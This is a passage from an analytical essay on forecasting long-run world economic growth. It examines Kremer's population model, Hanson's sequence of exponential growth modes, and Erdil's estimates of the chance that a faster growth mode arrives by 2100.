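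Kremer tested the theory without relying on world totals by comparing isolated regions. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with the most people should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans began to reconnect them around 1500. Kremer found that the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match by luck is unlikely.

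Kremer's ranking of regions could easily have another cause, though. Davidson points out that Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did, which might by itself explain why Australians did not take up farming. A ranking also doesn't show the path each region took, and the order would be the same if large populations reached the next step sooner. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate regions but gave up, since Eurasia dominates the world total and the atlas has only seven estimates for the Americas up to and including 1500. Kremer's result is decent evidence that population size mattered to technology, but it doesn't show whether growth followed a curve or a series of steps.

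### No acceleration since 1960

The recent slowdown is much better documented. From 1960 onwards, each entry in Roodman's series sits lower in the range of the model's predictions than the one before. In France, which he uses to represent the leading economies, income per person has grown more slowly than the model predicts in every entry after 1870. So the leading economies stopped accelerating well before the world as a whole did. That order makes sense if the cause was the demographic transition, which reached rich countries first.

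Once extra output stopped increasing the population, it made people richer and better educated instead. Machines and technology could still accumulate, but Davidson argues that this feedback was too weak to speed up growth unless labour also grew in response to output. Growth came to depend on how quickly the number of researchers was rising for other reasons.

Economists have built this change into models of the whole of history. In one by Charles Jones, population growth first rises with income, mostly because fewer people die, and later falls because well-paid people choose to work more and have fewer children. In another, by Oded Galor and David Weil, rapid technical change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better. Both models produce a long acceleration followed by steady growth. Jones, Galor and Weil designed them to do so, which makes the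 match with history weaker evidence for the models than it looks. But the models show that the slowdown is not necessarily evidence against the curve as a description of earlier centuries.

Roodman had difficulty with this explanation because US population growth fell by about three-quarters while income growth held steady. A partial answer is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the population while the share of people in research is rising, but that share can't rise forever.

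The rival explanation is that research now yields less. The number of researchers has grown exponentially while the growth rate of income has only stayed constant, which suggests that each further 1% improvement in technology takes more work than the last. Perhaps these diminishing returns ended the acceleration, and the fall in births just happened at about the same time.

Kremer's model gives a way to check. Let A be technology, p population and 1 − α the share of output due to land, whose quantity is fixed. The model, in the version Davidson analyses, has three parts:

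- Output is proportional to A × p^α.
- Population rises and falls with output, so income per person stays constant.
- Each year's gain in technology is proportional to A^φ × p, where a negative φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Constant income per person requires A to rise in proportion to p^(1−α). Putting that into the third line gives

growth rate of technology ∝ p^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ))

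Growth therefore speeds up as population rises if (1 − α)(1 − φ) is less than 1. Davidson takes φ = −2.1, a pessimistic figure compared with other estimates, from a study of American research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth then accelerates if land's share is below about 32%. Davidson considers this plausible and concludes that growth would have kept accelerating, even though research got harder, if population had still risen with output. If population instead grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, models of this kind give steady growth whether φ is 0.5 or −2. He therefore blames the demographic transition for the end of the acceleration.

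The margin is smaller than that conclusion suggests, because Kremer's high-end figure for land's share, one-third, would just prevent acceleration. Roodman's model, which includes capital, leaves far more room. With land's share at a tenth, φ could be as low as −9. On this evidence the demographic explanation seems better to me, but that depends on the model, and Davidson also thinks it reasonable to be unsure why the acceleration ended.

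The two explanations have different implications for the rest of the century. If falling births broke the feedback loop, anything that lets output increase the labour supply again could restore it, and Davidson's main candidate is AI that can replace workers. Without such a substitute, the same theory implies that economic growth will slow, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow. Davidson gives about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately sustained the steady economic growth of recent times. If declining research yields were the cause instead, extra labour might not be enough, and growth might not accelerate again unless research became easier. Davidson does not rule out research becoming easier, but the historical curve gives no reason to expect it.

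Roodman also leaves open the possibility that the steady growth of the past two centuries is a temporary departure from the long acceleration, in which case the original curve would still apply. But results have fallen further and further below its predictions for sixty years, which is hard to explain as a series of unrelated accidents.

More than one of these failures may have occurred, in which case a forecaster will need more than one replacement.

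| What has failed | What it leaves standing | Replacement it points to |
|---|---|---|
| The figures before about 1000 | Acceleration from 1000 to the mid-twentieth century | The same curve, fitted to later data, with a later and less certain date |
| Only the claim that B = 1 | Acceleration with a smaller B | The same curve with a smaller B |
| The smooth shape | Large increases in growth around the rise of farming and of industry | A sequence of growth modes, or the base rate of past accelerations |
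| The recent decades, because births fell as incomes rose | The feedback loop, wherever output can add to labour | Slowing growth by default, or acceleration restarted from today's rate if labour can accumulate again |
| The recent decades, because research yields less | The record of past acceleration, but little reason to expect more | Steady or slowing growth |

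## Fitting a sequence of growth modes instead

Hanson modeled long-run growth as a series of steps in a paper he drafted in 1998 and revised several times. He fitted a handful of exponential growth modes to the whole record, then used the differences between them to estimate how fast the economy would grow in the next mode and when that mode would begin. Roodman credits him with the first study of output, as opposed to population, over such a long span.

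### Four exponentials

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) takes most of its data from De Long. For dates before 10,000 BCE, De Long had relied on forty-year-old speculation from a single source. Hanson replaced this with two newer population estimates: ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The May 2000 revision of the paper has 54 data points. Hanson measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level, so for most of history output nearly equals population.

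The estimated growth rate for the hunting era therefore depends on about three numbers. If population rose from ten thousand to about 4 million by 10,000 BCE, it doubled 8.6 times in just under two million years, or on average once every 230,000 years. Nobody knows whether it rose steadily. The geneticists Hanson cites wrote only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period.

In Hanson's simplest model, world output is the sum of several growth modes, each doubling at its own fixed pace. A slow mode dominates at first because it starts larger, but a faster one later overtakes it. Hanson chose the starting sizes and doubling times that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four modes gave an average error of 1.8%, and three gave a visibly worse fit. The best single accelerating curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

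| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Halvings of the doubling time on arrival | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

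The fourth column shows how much faster each mode grew than the one before, measured in halvings of the doubling time. Farming's figure is 8.1, which means the economy grew about 270 times faster under farming than under hunting.

Hanson also uses the growth of the largest animal brains as a stage before hunting, though it is not one of the four fitted modes. He starts from the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common in the fossil record. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brains doubled relative to body size about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. Hanson concedes that brain size doesn't translate directly into world output, but including it adds one more past transition to a method that has very few to learn from.

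Hanson could not match the mode with a 58-year doubling time to any recognisable kind of economy. He suspected that the fit needed it only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual to be described by a sum of two exponentials, in which the faster one takes over fairly abruptly.

### Gradual transitions

Hanson's alternative was to combine the modes with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the old mode and y the new one, total output is

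C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and the weight on the new one is

w = y^a ÷ (x^a + y^a)

Suppose the new mode has become ten times as large as the old. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum, and the new mode gets 91% of the weight. If a is 2.4, the new mode gets 99.6%, so the old mode has almost no effect on growth. If a is 0.094, the new mode gets only 55%, and growth stays well below the new mode's own rate for a long time.

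Hanson takes a value above 1 to mean that the two modes compete, and a value below 1 to mean that they help each other. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry were more complementary, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better technology. To combine more than two modes, Hanson applies the formula repeatedly, joining farming to hunting and then industry to the result.

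| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Halvings of the doubling time on arrival | Doublings of output due to the mode | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

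This version needs only three modes, all of them named. It has the same number of free parameters as the sum of four exponentials. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the four-exponential version. Hanson prefers it, but its statistical advantage is slight, and the two versions lead to very different forecasts.

In the preferred version, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, though the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson attributes this to the transition being only half complete. With his parameters, industry's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% in about 1806 to 50% in 2020 and 90% in about 2234. This implies that much of what most people call the industrial economy belongs to the old mode.

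Hanson looked for something that had been growing at the new pace well before output did, and found it in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers had doubled every ten years. He suggests, "though only weakly", that the new mode was a different way of creating and spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists. A forecaster could use this pattern to look for the next mode, which might already exist as a small, fast-growing part of the economy. But Hanson also says such sectors almost always slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them.

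### Extrapolating to the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that two numbers are drawn anew at each transition from fixed distributions: how many times the doubling time halves, and how many times output doubles before the next transition. He can then treat past values as samples from the same distributions as the next ones.

In the preferred version, the current doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Past transitions halved the doubling time 7.2, 7.3 or 7.9 times. Dividing 2,300 days by 2^7.2, or 147, gives 15.7 days, and halving it 7.9 times gives 9.6 days. If the next transition is similar, output would then double every one to two weeks or so. The next table gives Hanson's own figures for both versions, with the growth each would produce if it lasted a full year.

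| Version | Past halvings | Next doubling time | Growth in output over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 7.9 | 1.3 weeks | about a trillionfold |
| Preferred | 7.3 | 2.1 weeks | about 30 millionfold |
| Preferred | 7.2 | 2.3 weeks | about 7 millionfold |
| Four exponentials | 8.1 | 0.05 years | about a millionfold |
| Four exponentials | 7.2 | 0.1 years | about a thousandfold |
| Four exponentials | 3.9 | 1 year | 100% |
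| Four exponentials | 1.9 | 4 years | 19% |

Hanson calls the preferred result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from three numbers that happen to be close together. One compares human populations with animal brains, and two depend on the thinly documented hunting era.

Only the four-year doubling time implies growth below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. It comes from treating the change from farming to industry as two transitions, with the mysterious 58-year mode in the middle. If the two count as a single transition, the doubling time fell from 860 years to 15, about 57-fold, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about three months. An economy that doubles every 15 years needs to grow only about six times faster to cross the threshold, so the forecast holds even if the next speed-up is much smaller than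 the ones that brought farming and industry. It would fail if the next speed-up resembled the small last step in the four-exponential version.

The dates are much less consistent. Hanson measures how long a mode lasts in two ways. The first counts the doublings it adds to world output, compared with what the earlier modes would have produced alone. The second counts how many times the mode itself doubles while it is the largest. For farming, the second count covers 4856 BCE to 2020, or 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If industry also lasts for 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each from 2020, it ends in about 2067.

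| If industry lasts as many doublings as | Four exponentials | Preferred version, growth in world output | Preferred version, the mode's own doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 58-year mode | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brain size | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published the table's figures, and no transition had occurred. In the preferred version, industry had already doubled world output more times than either farming or hunting did, so under the first count only the comparison with animal brains gives a date in the future. Five of the dates fall between 2032 and 2075, but they are not independent evidence, because all of them are calculated from the same few past modes.

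Under this model, a transition to weekly or fortnightly doublings would come with little warning, so several decades of ordinary growth would not be strong evidence against one. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same exponent as the last transition, the new mode's weight in the growth rate would rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. In one of Hanson's examples, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, if nothing slowed it down, output would have grown by a larger factor than it did from 2 million BCE to 2040. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006) gives a similar example, in which annual growth is 6% in 2040 and 8% in 2042, then 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in the following four years.

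### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time became shorter as he revised the paper. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email announcing the first results, Hanson (1998) gave a range from one month to four years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he was measuring it in weeks. His follow-up message of April 2000 also gave weeks and called the prediction "fantastic and radical". In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he gives the doubling time in days but is more cautious about the evidence, writing that it "weakly suggests" such a mode.

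| Version | When the next mode arrives | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within 50 years or so | one month to four years |
| March to May 2000 | within a century | weeks |
| Later abstract | within a century | days |
| 2006 essay | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |

The four-year end of the range matches what the sum of four exponentials still gave in May 2000, so the range narrowed because Hanson adopted a version without the 58-year mode, not because world output changed course between 1998 and 2000. The two versions differ in how they describe a single transition in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the data barely favour one description over the other.

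The later statements also switch between industry's observed and theoretical growth rates. The 2006 essay says to expect the next mode within seven doublings of the industrial economy, which it puts at seventy years, or ten years per doubling. But it also says output has been doubling about every fifteen years. At that rate, seven doublings would take 105 years, moving the deadline from 2076 to 2111.

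Hanson returned to the argument in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he named machine intelligence as a technology that could bring about the next transition. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he expects growth to speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, so that an economy now doubling every 15 years would double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. The stated range roughly fits a current doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth would pass the 30% threshold either way, so the slip mainly affects how dramatic the forecast sounds.

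In another paper published in June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) put the date much later. He divided growth into a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He judged that historical trends pointed to the fast mode starting in about a century and a half, around 2150. The two papers use different models, and a forecaster who had read only one of them in 1998 could have settled on a date a century away from the other's.

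### Testing the growth modes

Hanson checked his method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow by 2000. The four-exponential version predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred version 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred version estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, close to the later estimate of 6.3, but had industry becoming the largest mode in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

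The forty-year error matters because the preferred version counts the doublings of industry from the date industry becomes the largest mode. If that date is 2060, the predicted dates for the next transition, 2067 and 2075, both move past 2100. The test is also easier than forecasting the next transition, which requires predicting a mode that has not yet begun. The fit only had to continue an industrial speed-up that was well under way by 1900.

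A closer test would be to forecast industry from the modes before it, using the preferred version's parameters. Suppose someone in the farming era knew that the doubling time had halved 7.3 and 7.9 times at the two earlier transitions. Applying those halvings to farming's 909-year doubling time gives 5.8 or 3.8 years, which is close to the fitted 6.3 and somewhat faster than anything yet observed. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, industry would have become the largest mode in about 3235. That is twelve centuries late but only 1.3 farming doublings, and 1.3 doublings at the industrial pace take about eight years. The method does better on this test than the date suggests, although one successful forecast made with hindsight can't establish a pattern.

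The preferred version does poorly on the years since 2000, which test it without hindsight. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, but the transition to that rate is so gradual that Hanson's parameters imply growth of only 5.1% in 2000, 5.7% in 2019 and, if no new mode appears, about 8% in 2100. They imply that output would grow 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019. According to Roodman, it doubled, which is 3.7% a year.

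Part of the difference comes from the data. The series Hanson used includes an allowance for new kinds of goods, which raises output fourfold over two centuries, and Roodman's does not. If the allowance grew evenly, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, and output on Hanson's measure would have grown 2.3-fold, close to the 2.4-fold increase implied by the four-exponential version. The preferred version's forecast for the twentieth century was too low when it was fitted to data up to 1900, and its forecast for the twenty-first is now too high.

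There is also no sign of the gradual rise in the leading economies. Davidson says recent data suggest that their growth in income per person is, if anything, slowing down. Two decades are too short to rule out a transition that takes four centuries, but they don't support the idea that the economy is heading towards 12% growth. Dropping that idea makes the next mode slower, but even starting from the 15-year doubling time, a speed-up of between 147 and 239 times would mean the economy doubled every three to five weeks.

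Hanson also tested the model against archaeological evidence in an undated blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. The post says that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many archaeologists had instead described a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites newer finds as support for a gradual change, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that contained objects typical of much later villages, and evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought.

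These finds fit the post better than they fit the paper. In the paper, farming displaced hunting abruptly, with an exponent of 2.4. At the fitted growth rates, farming's weight would have risen from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is far too short for an acceleration lasting 95,000 years. If the transition was that gradual, the exponent for farming is wrong, and the fitted doubling times may also have to change. The finds are also evidence about tools and settlements, which may have changed long before or after growth did. Since Hanson published the prediction alongside the results that supported it, the test was not demanding.

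The fit may have a numerical problem. Roodman replicated the paper in "Revisiting Hanson's 'Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes'". Tamay Besiroglu, an economics and computing researcher then at the research institute Epoch AI, says in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that Roodman traced one of Hanson's results to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and a fault in the fitting routine. Besiroglu did not say which result, or whether the forecast would change.

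Such a problem could arise because a quantity that doubles every 6.3 years has to be halved more than 300,000 times to reach its size two million years ago, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a number to zero after about a thousand halvings. Until someone checks the affected figures, a forecaster should be wary of relying on the second digit of any of Hanson's parameters, or on the close agreement between 7.2, 7.3 and 7.9.

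### Where new modes come from

Hanson's fitted equations describe how large each mode was at each date, but they don't explain why a new one appears. Separately, he suggests two possible reasons. Some kinds of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or people may make more attempts to discover a new mode when the economy is larger, so that a discovery tends to come at around the same scale.

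Roodman points out that a simple set of equations, which Hanson does not use, could produce the sum of exponentials. In those equations, each mode grows at its own constant rate from the beginning. Taken literally, this means that the growth behind every later economic revolution was already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too low to notice. This is strange because halving the industrial mode every 15 years going back from 1903 brings it below one person's subsistence sometime in the fifteenth century, with about 130,000 halvings left before the start of the series.

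It is more natural to think that new modes begin at some point, but then a forecaster needs a theory of what makes them begin. Roodman has said he knows of no compact theory that does this with a few equations whose solutions come in episodes. The accelerating-growth model has an advantage here because its one equation covers every date. Without an equivalent for growth modes, the only reason to expect the next speed-up to resemble the earlier ones is that the earlier ones resemble each other, and there are only two or three of them.

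Roodman also objects that Hanson stops after one new mode. Hanson thinks that even a fairly slow new mode, with output doubling every two years, would end within forty years if it lasted twenty doublings, and that the economy would probably reach physical limits within a few decades at most. But nothing in the extrapolation requires stopping there. If each mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before, the mode after industry doubles output every 15 days and lasts four months. The one after that doubles output every two and a half hours and lasts less than a day, and the next is over in about eight minutes. The durations add up to a little over four months, at which point output is infinite, so a sequence of exponential growth modes leads to the same singularity as the accelerating curve.

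Hanson's tables also imply a scale effect (B). In his preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times, giving a B of 7.9 ÷ 8.9, or 0.89. For the change from farming to industry, B is 0.95. In the four-exponential version, the two most recent steps give 0.52 and 0.59, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for a smooth curve. Hanson assumes that future modes will repeat these ratios, so growth in his model accelerates with the size of the economy, as it does in Roodman's, but in jumps.

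This makes the agreement that impressed Karnofsky less surprising. Both forecasts assume that the growth rate will keep rising with output as it did in the past, and the same two great speed-ups determine how steeply it rises in both, so Hanson's does not independently confirm the accelerating curve. Karnofsky allowed that growth modes might not follow a regular pattern. A forecaster who believes in the modes but doubts the pattern can't use Hanson's dates or doubling times.

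## Turning growth modes into a probability for this century

A list of growth modes shows that the world economy has jumped to a faster pace before. To estimate how likely another jump is by 2100, a forecaster also has to assume something about how long modes last. Hanson assumed that the present mode would last as many doublings as an earlier one, which gave him dates for the next jump.

In "Phase transitions and AGI", an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, Ege Erdil makes the weaker assumption that growth modes vary randomly in length. From the two completed modes, he estimates a chance of about 14% that the present one, the third, will end within the next two doublings of world output.

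### A constant risk per doubling

Erdil starts from estimates that output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode and 7.5 times during farming, and has doubled about ten times so far under industry. The first two estimates come from Hanson, one from each of his fitted versions.

He then supposes that every mode runs the same risk of ending in each doubling, however long it has already lasted. A drinking glass in a busy kitchen is similar: having survived a year makes it no more likely to break tomorrow. Statisticians say that such lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. (The word describes the lengths of the modes here, not the growth within them.)

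Call the risk r. Nobody knows its value, but some values make the record more probable than others:

- The hunting mode got through 8.9 doublings and then ended, which has a probability proportional to e^(−8.9r) × r.
- The farming mode did the same after 7.5 doublings, which gives e^(−7.5r) × r.
- The industrial mode has got through ten doublings without ending, which gives e^(−10r).

Multiplying these together gives r² × e^(−26.4r), which depends only on the number of transitions (two) and the number of doublings (26.4). The best-fitting value of r is 2 ÷ 26.4, or 7.6% per doubling, but two events are too few to estimate r precisely. A risk of 2% or 20% per doubling makes the record only three or four times less probable than a risk of 7.6% does.

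Erdil therefore averages over all possible values of r. This requires a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each value was before anyone looked at the record. He uses one that favours no particular scale, so a risk between 0.1% and 1% starts with the same weight as one between 1% and 10%. Such a prior gives the same answer whatever unit of time is used. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows why this matters with the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67%. The other treats the same decade as ten yearly trials and gets 52%, a difference due entirely to the choice of unit.

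With that prior, the average works out as

chance of no transition in the next t doublings = (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + t))²

For two doublings this is (26.4 ÷ 28.4)², or 0.864, which leaves a 14% chance of a transition.

Erdil did not extend this calculation to 2100, so the figures for that date below, including all the variations, are new calculations based on his method. If no transition came first, output would double 3.2 times in the roughly 74 years remaining at 3% growth, and 2.1 times at 2%.

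| Growth until then | Doublings left before 2100 | Chance of a transition, exponential lengths | Chance of a transition, Pareto lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 3.2 | 20% | 7% |
| 2% a year | 2.1 | 14% | 5% |

The last column uses a different distribution of lengths, which Erdil also tried. In both columns, slower growth lowers the probability because the economy doubles fewer times in the time available.

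The choice of prior also matters with so little data. The rule that Sevilla and Erdil finally recommend adds one imaginary event to those observed, partly so that the formula still works when no events have been observed. Adding this event would change the exponent from 2 to 3 and raise the chance of a transition by 2100 from 20% to 29%. They warn that it makes forecasts more aggressive, and that the rule works poorly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

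Steady growth today does little to lower these figures, because Erdil, like Hanson, expects little warning of a transition. He estimates that signs appear less than half a doubling time beforehand, which is currently less than a decade.

### When some modes last far longer than others

Under the exponential distribution, a mode that has lasted ten doublings is as likely to end during its next doubling as a new one. Under a Pareto distribution, that risk falls as the mode gets older, just as a book that has been in print for a century is likely to stay in print longer than a new one. Pareto distributions also have heavy tails, so they give substantial probability to extremely large values.

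Erdil applied the Pareto distribution to the number of doublings plus one. The calculation is the same as before, except that natural logarithms replace the lengths:

- The two completed modes contribute ln 9.9 and ln 8.5, and the present one contributes ln 11. The total is 6.83.
- Another 3.2 doublings would add ln(14.2 ÷ 11), or about 0.255.
- The chance of no transition is (6.83 ÷ 7.085)², or 93%.

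That leaves the 7% in the table. The present risk is about 2.7% per doubling under this model, compared with 7.6% under the exponential one.

Erdil prefers the exponential distribution because the Pareto model implies that the industrial mode will last implausibly long. It gives a median of about 175 more doublings and a one-in-four chance of more than 10,000. The number of doublings is a logarithm of output, so a heavy tail in doublings means a far heavier tail in output. Erdil doubts that 9,000 doublings are physically possible, let alone within one mode.

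This is a good objection to the tail, and the tail affects the forecast for 2100. If a forecaster rules out more than 100 further doublings, which would multiply output by about 10^30, and rescales the remaining probabilities, the chance of a transition by 2100 rises from 7% to 16%, most of the way to the exponential answer. But the industrial mode might end because physical limits stop growth, with no faster mode following. Erdil's method counts every ending as a speed-up, because both endings in the record were. Hanson allowed that the economy may be near its fundamental limits, with no faster mode available. A forecaster who gives that a one-in-five chance should cut all of these probabilities by roughly a fifth.

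The difference between 20% and 7% also affects how much other evidence a forecaster needs. In the Metaculus essay, Erdil converts the 14% chance of a transition within two doublings into odds of about 1 to 6. Reaching even odds would take evidence six times as likely if a transition was that close as if it was not. He did not think progress in AI up to then came near that standard. For a transition by 2100, the required factor is about 4 for a forecaster who starts from the exponential model and 13 for one who starts from the Pareto. Erdil later gave more weight to such evidence. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which he wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

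### When every mode lasts about the same

Hanson read the same record differently. Finney's (2004) mailing-list post, *Robin Hanson*, reproduces *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, in which Hanson stresses that the recent modes are similar in length and that industry has already gone through "a bit over nine" doublings. If modes have a characteristic length of eight or nine doublings, the next transition is overdue.

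Suppose the lengths of growth modes follow a bell curve with a mean of 8.2 doublings, the average of Erdil's two figures, and a standard deviation of one doubling, which is roughly what those figures suggest. A mode that has already lasted ten doublings would then be almost certain to end within another 3.2. With a standard deviation of three doublings, the chance is still 82%. The same two observations can therefore lead to a probability anywhere from 7% to near certainty, depending on what the forecaster assumes about lengths in general.

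The data only slightly favour regular lengths. If lengths followed an exponential distribution, two of them would be as close as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings only about one time in twelve. But if the standard deviation were one doubling, a mode would have less than a 4% chance of lasting ten doublings, and anyone who held that view in 1990 would have expected the transition before now.

Hanson's essay, too, allowed for a wide range of doublings per growth mode. Its deadline of about seven more doublings would bring the industrial mode to sixteen, the number it gives for the largest animals. It also lists the expansion of the universe as a growth mode, which has barely completed one doubling. The modes look similar in length only if one leaves out those before humans.

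Erdil also tried a gamma distribution, which can represent both nearly equal and very unequal lengths. He reports that the results were "somewhat more pessimistic" than with the exponential, meaning that the transition came slightly later. That is surprising, because with two such similar observations one would expect the gamma to lean towards regular lengths and an earlier transition. He says the calculation was difficult and gives no figures for it.

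### Doublings, years or total output

All of these models measure a growth mode's duration in doublings of output. The historical record doesn't require this, and the choice of unit can affect the probability even more than the choice of distribution. The next table uses the exponential distribution, Erdil's prior and 3% growth throughout, and varies only the unit of duration.

| What carries a constant risk | Hunting | Farming | Industry so far | Chance of a transition by 2100 |
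|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each calendar year | 2 million | 6,700 | 200 | 0.007% |
| Each doubling of output | 8.9 | 7.5 | 10 | 20% |
| Each trillion dollars of output | 540 | 450 | 2,600 | 98% |

Assuming that a new growth mode is equally likely to begin in any year gives a tiny probability for this century, because the two million years of hunting dominate the estimate. This assumption also fits the history badly, because if hunting and farming had the same yearly chance of ending, the chance of their lengths differing by a factor of 300, as they do, would be less than 1%.

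The clock in the last row follows from Hanson's suggestion that people make more attempts to find a new mode when the economy is larger, so the chance of success should depend on total economic activity so far. The entries are rough sums of annual output, based on Roodman's series for farming and industry and on subsistence incomes for hunters. Another 74 years of 3% growth would add about $24,000 trillion, more than six times everything produced since the start of the hunting mode, so a transition by 2100 looks almost inevitable. But industry has already produced more than twice as much as the two earlier modes combined without being replaced by a new mode. On this clock, the chance that it would last this long was only about 7%. Counting doublings fits much better, because given the first two modes, the chance that the third would last at least ten doublings was 39%.

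Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced a similar problem when estimating the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He argues that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one because it brought much less technological progress. He counts an average year between 1956, when AI research began, and 2020 as one trial and scales the others to match. Treating all years alike would give nearly 7,000 failed trials between 5000 BCE and 1956. His method gives 220 if he weights years by economic growth, 168 if by population, and 139 if by growth in French income per person, his measure of technology.

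Davidson measures time by technological progress and assumes that two transformative developments have occurred so far. From this he derives a chance of about 1 in 130 per year that another one occurs. He treats this as an upper limit on the annual chance of AGI, since a transformative development need not be AGI. If the chance stayed at 1 in 130 per year, the probability of at least one such development over the next 74 years would be 44%. This is about twice the exponential estimate, although both rest on a similar view of what history contains.

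Doublings are a reasonable middle choice and best match the three lengths in the record. But the match is weak support, because Erdil built his model on a similarity in doublings that Hanson had already noticed.

### Changing the list of modes

Adding the growth of animal brains as a third completed mode, with sixteen doublings, hardly changes Erdil's result. There are now three transitions in 42.4 doublings, so the average risk per doubling is almost the same as before, and the exponential model gives 19% by 2100. The Pareto model still gives 7%. The bell-curve estimate changes much more, because the mode lengths of 16, 8.9 and 7.5 doublings no longer cluster around one value. Their mean is 10.8 and their standard deviation is 4.6, which lowers the chance of a transition by 2100 from near certainty to about 47%.

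The length of the industrial mode depends on when it began and how one measures output. Hanson's preferred version had a little over nine doublings by 2000, and one more by 2019 makes about ten. But about two of those doublings come from the allowance for new kinds of goods in his data. In Roodman's series, output has doubled about seven times since 1820 and eight times since 1500. Going back ten doublings would place the start of the industrial mode before the year 1. Using seven doublings in Erdil's formula raises the chance by 2100 to 22%, and using eight raises it to 21%.

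The probability changes much more if we take Hanson's preferred version literally. In that version, industry became the largest mode only in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years. If we count the mode's own doublings, industry has completed about one and has almost twelve more to go before 2100. Erdil's method then gives 64% with exponential lengths and 46% with Pareto lengths. But this version has overpredicted growth since 2000, so the 20% figure seems safer to me.

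Uncertainty about prehistory matters less than one might expect. Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, and Erdil notes that the hunting mode may have begun around 200,000 BCE instead of 2 million BCE. A later start would shorten the doubling time but would not change the number of doublings, because population doubles the same number of times in growing from ten thousand people to four million, however long that takes.

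The count depends on the starting population. Starting with a thousand people adds 3.3 doublings to the hunting mode and gives an exponential estimate of 18% for 2100. Starting with a hundred thousand removes 3.3 doublings and gives 23%. A forecaster who doesn't trust the hunting era data at all can drop that era, which leaves one transition in 17.5 doublings and a 15% chance of another by 2100.

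### From a transition to explosive growth

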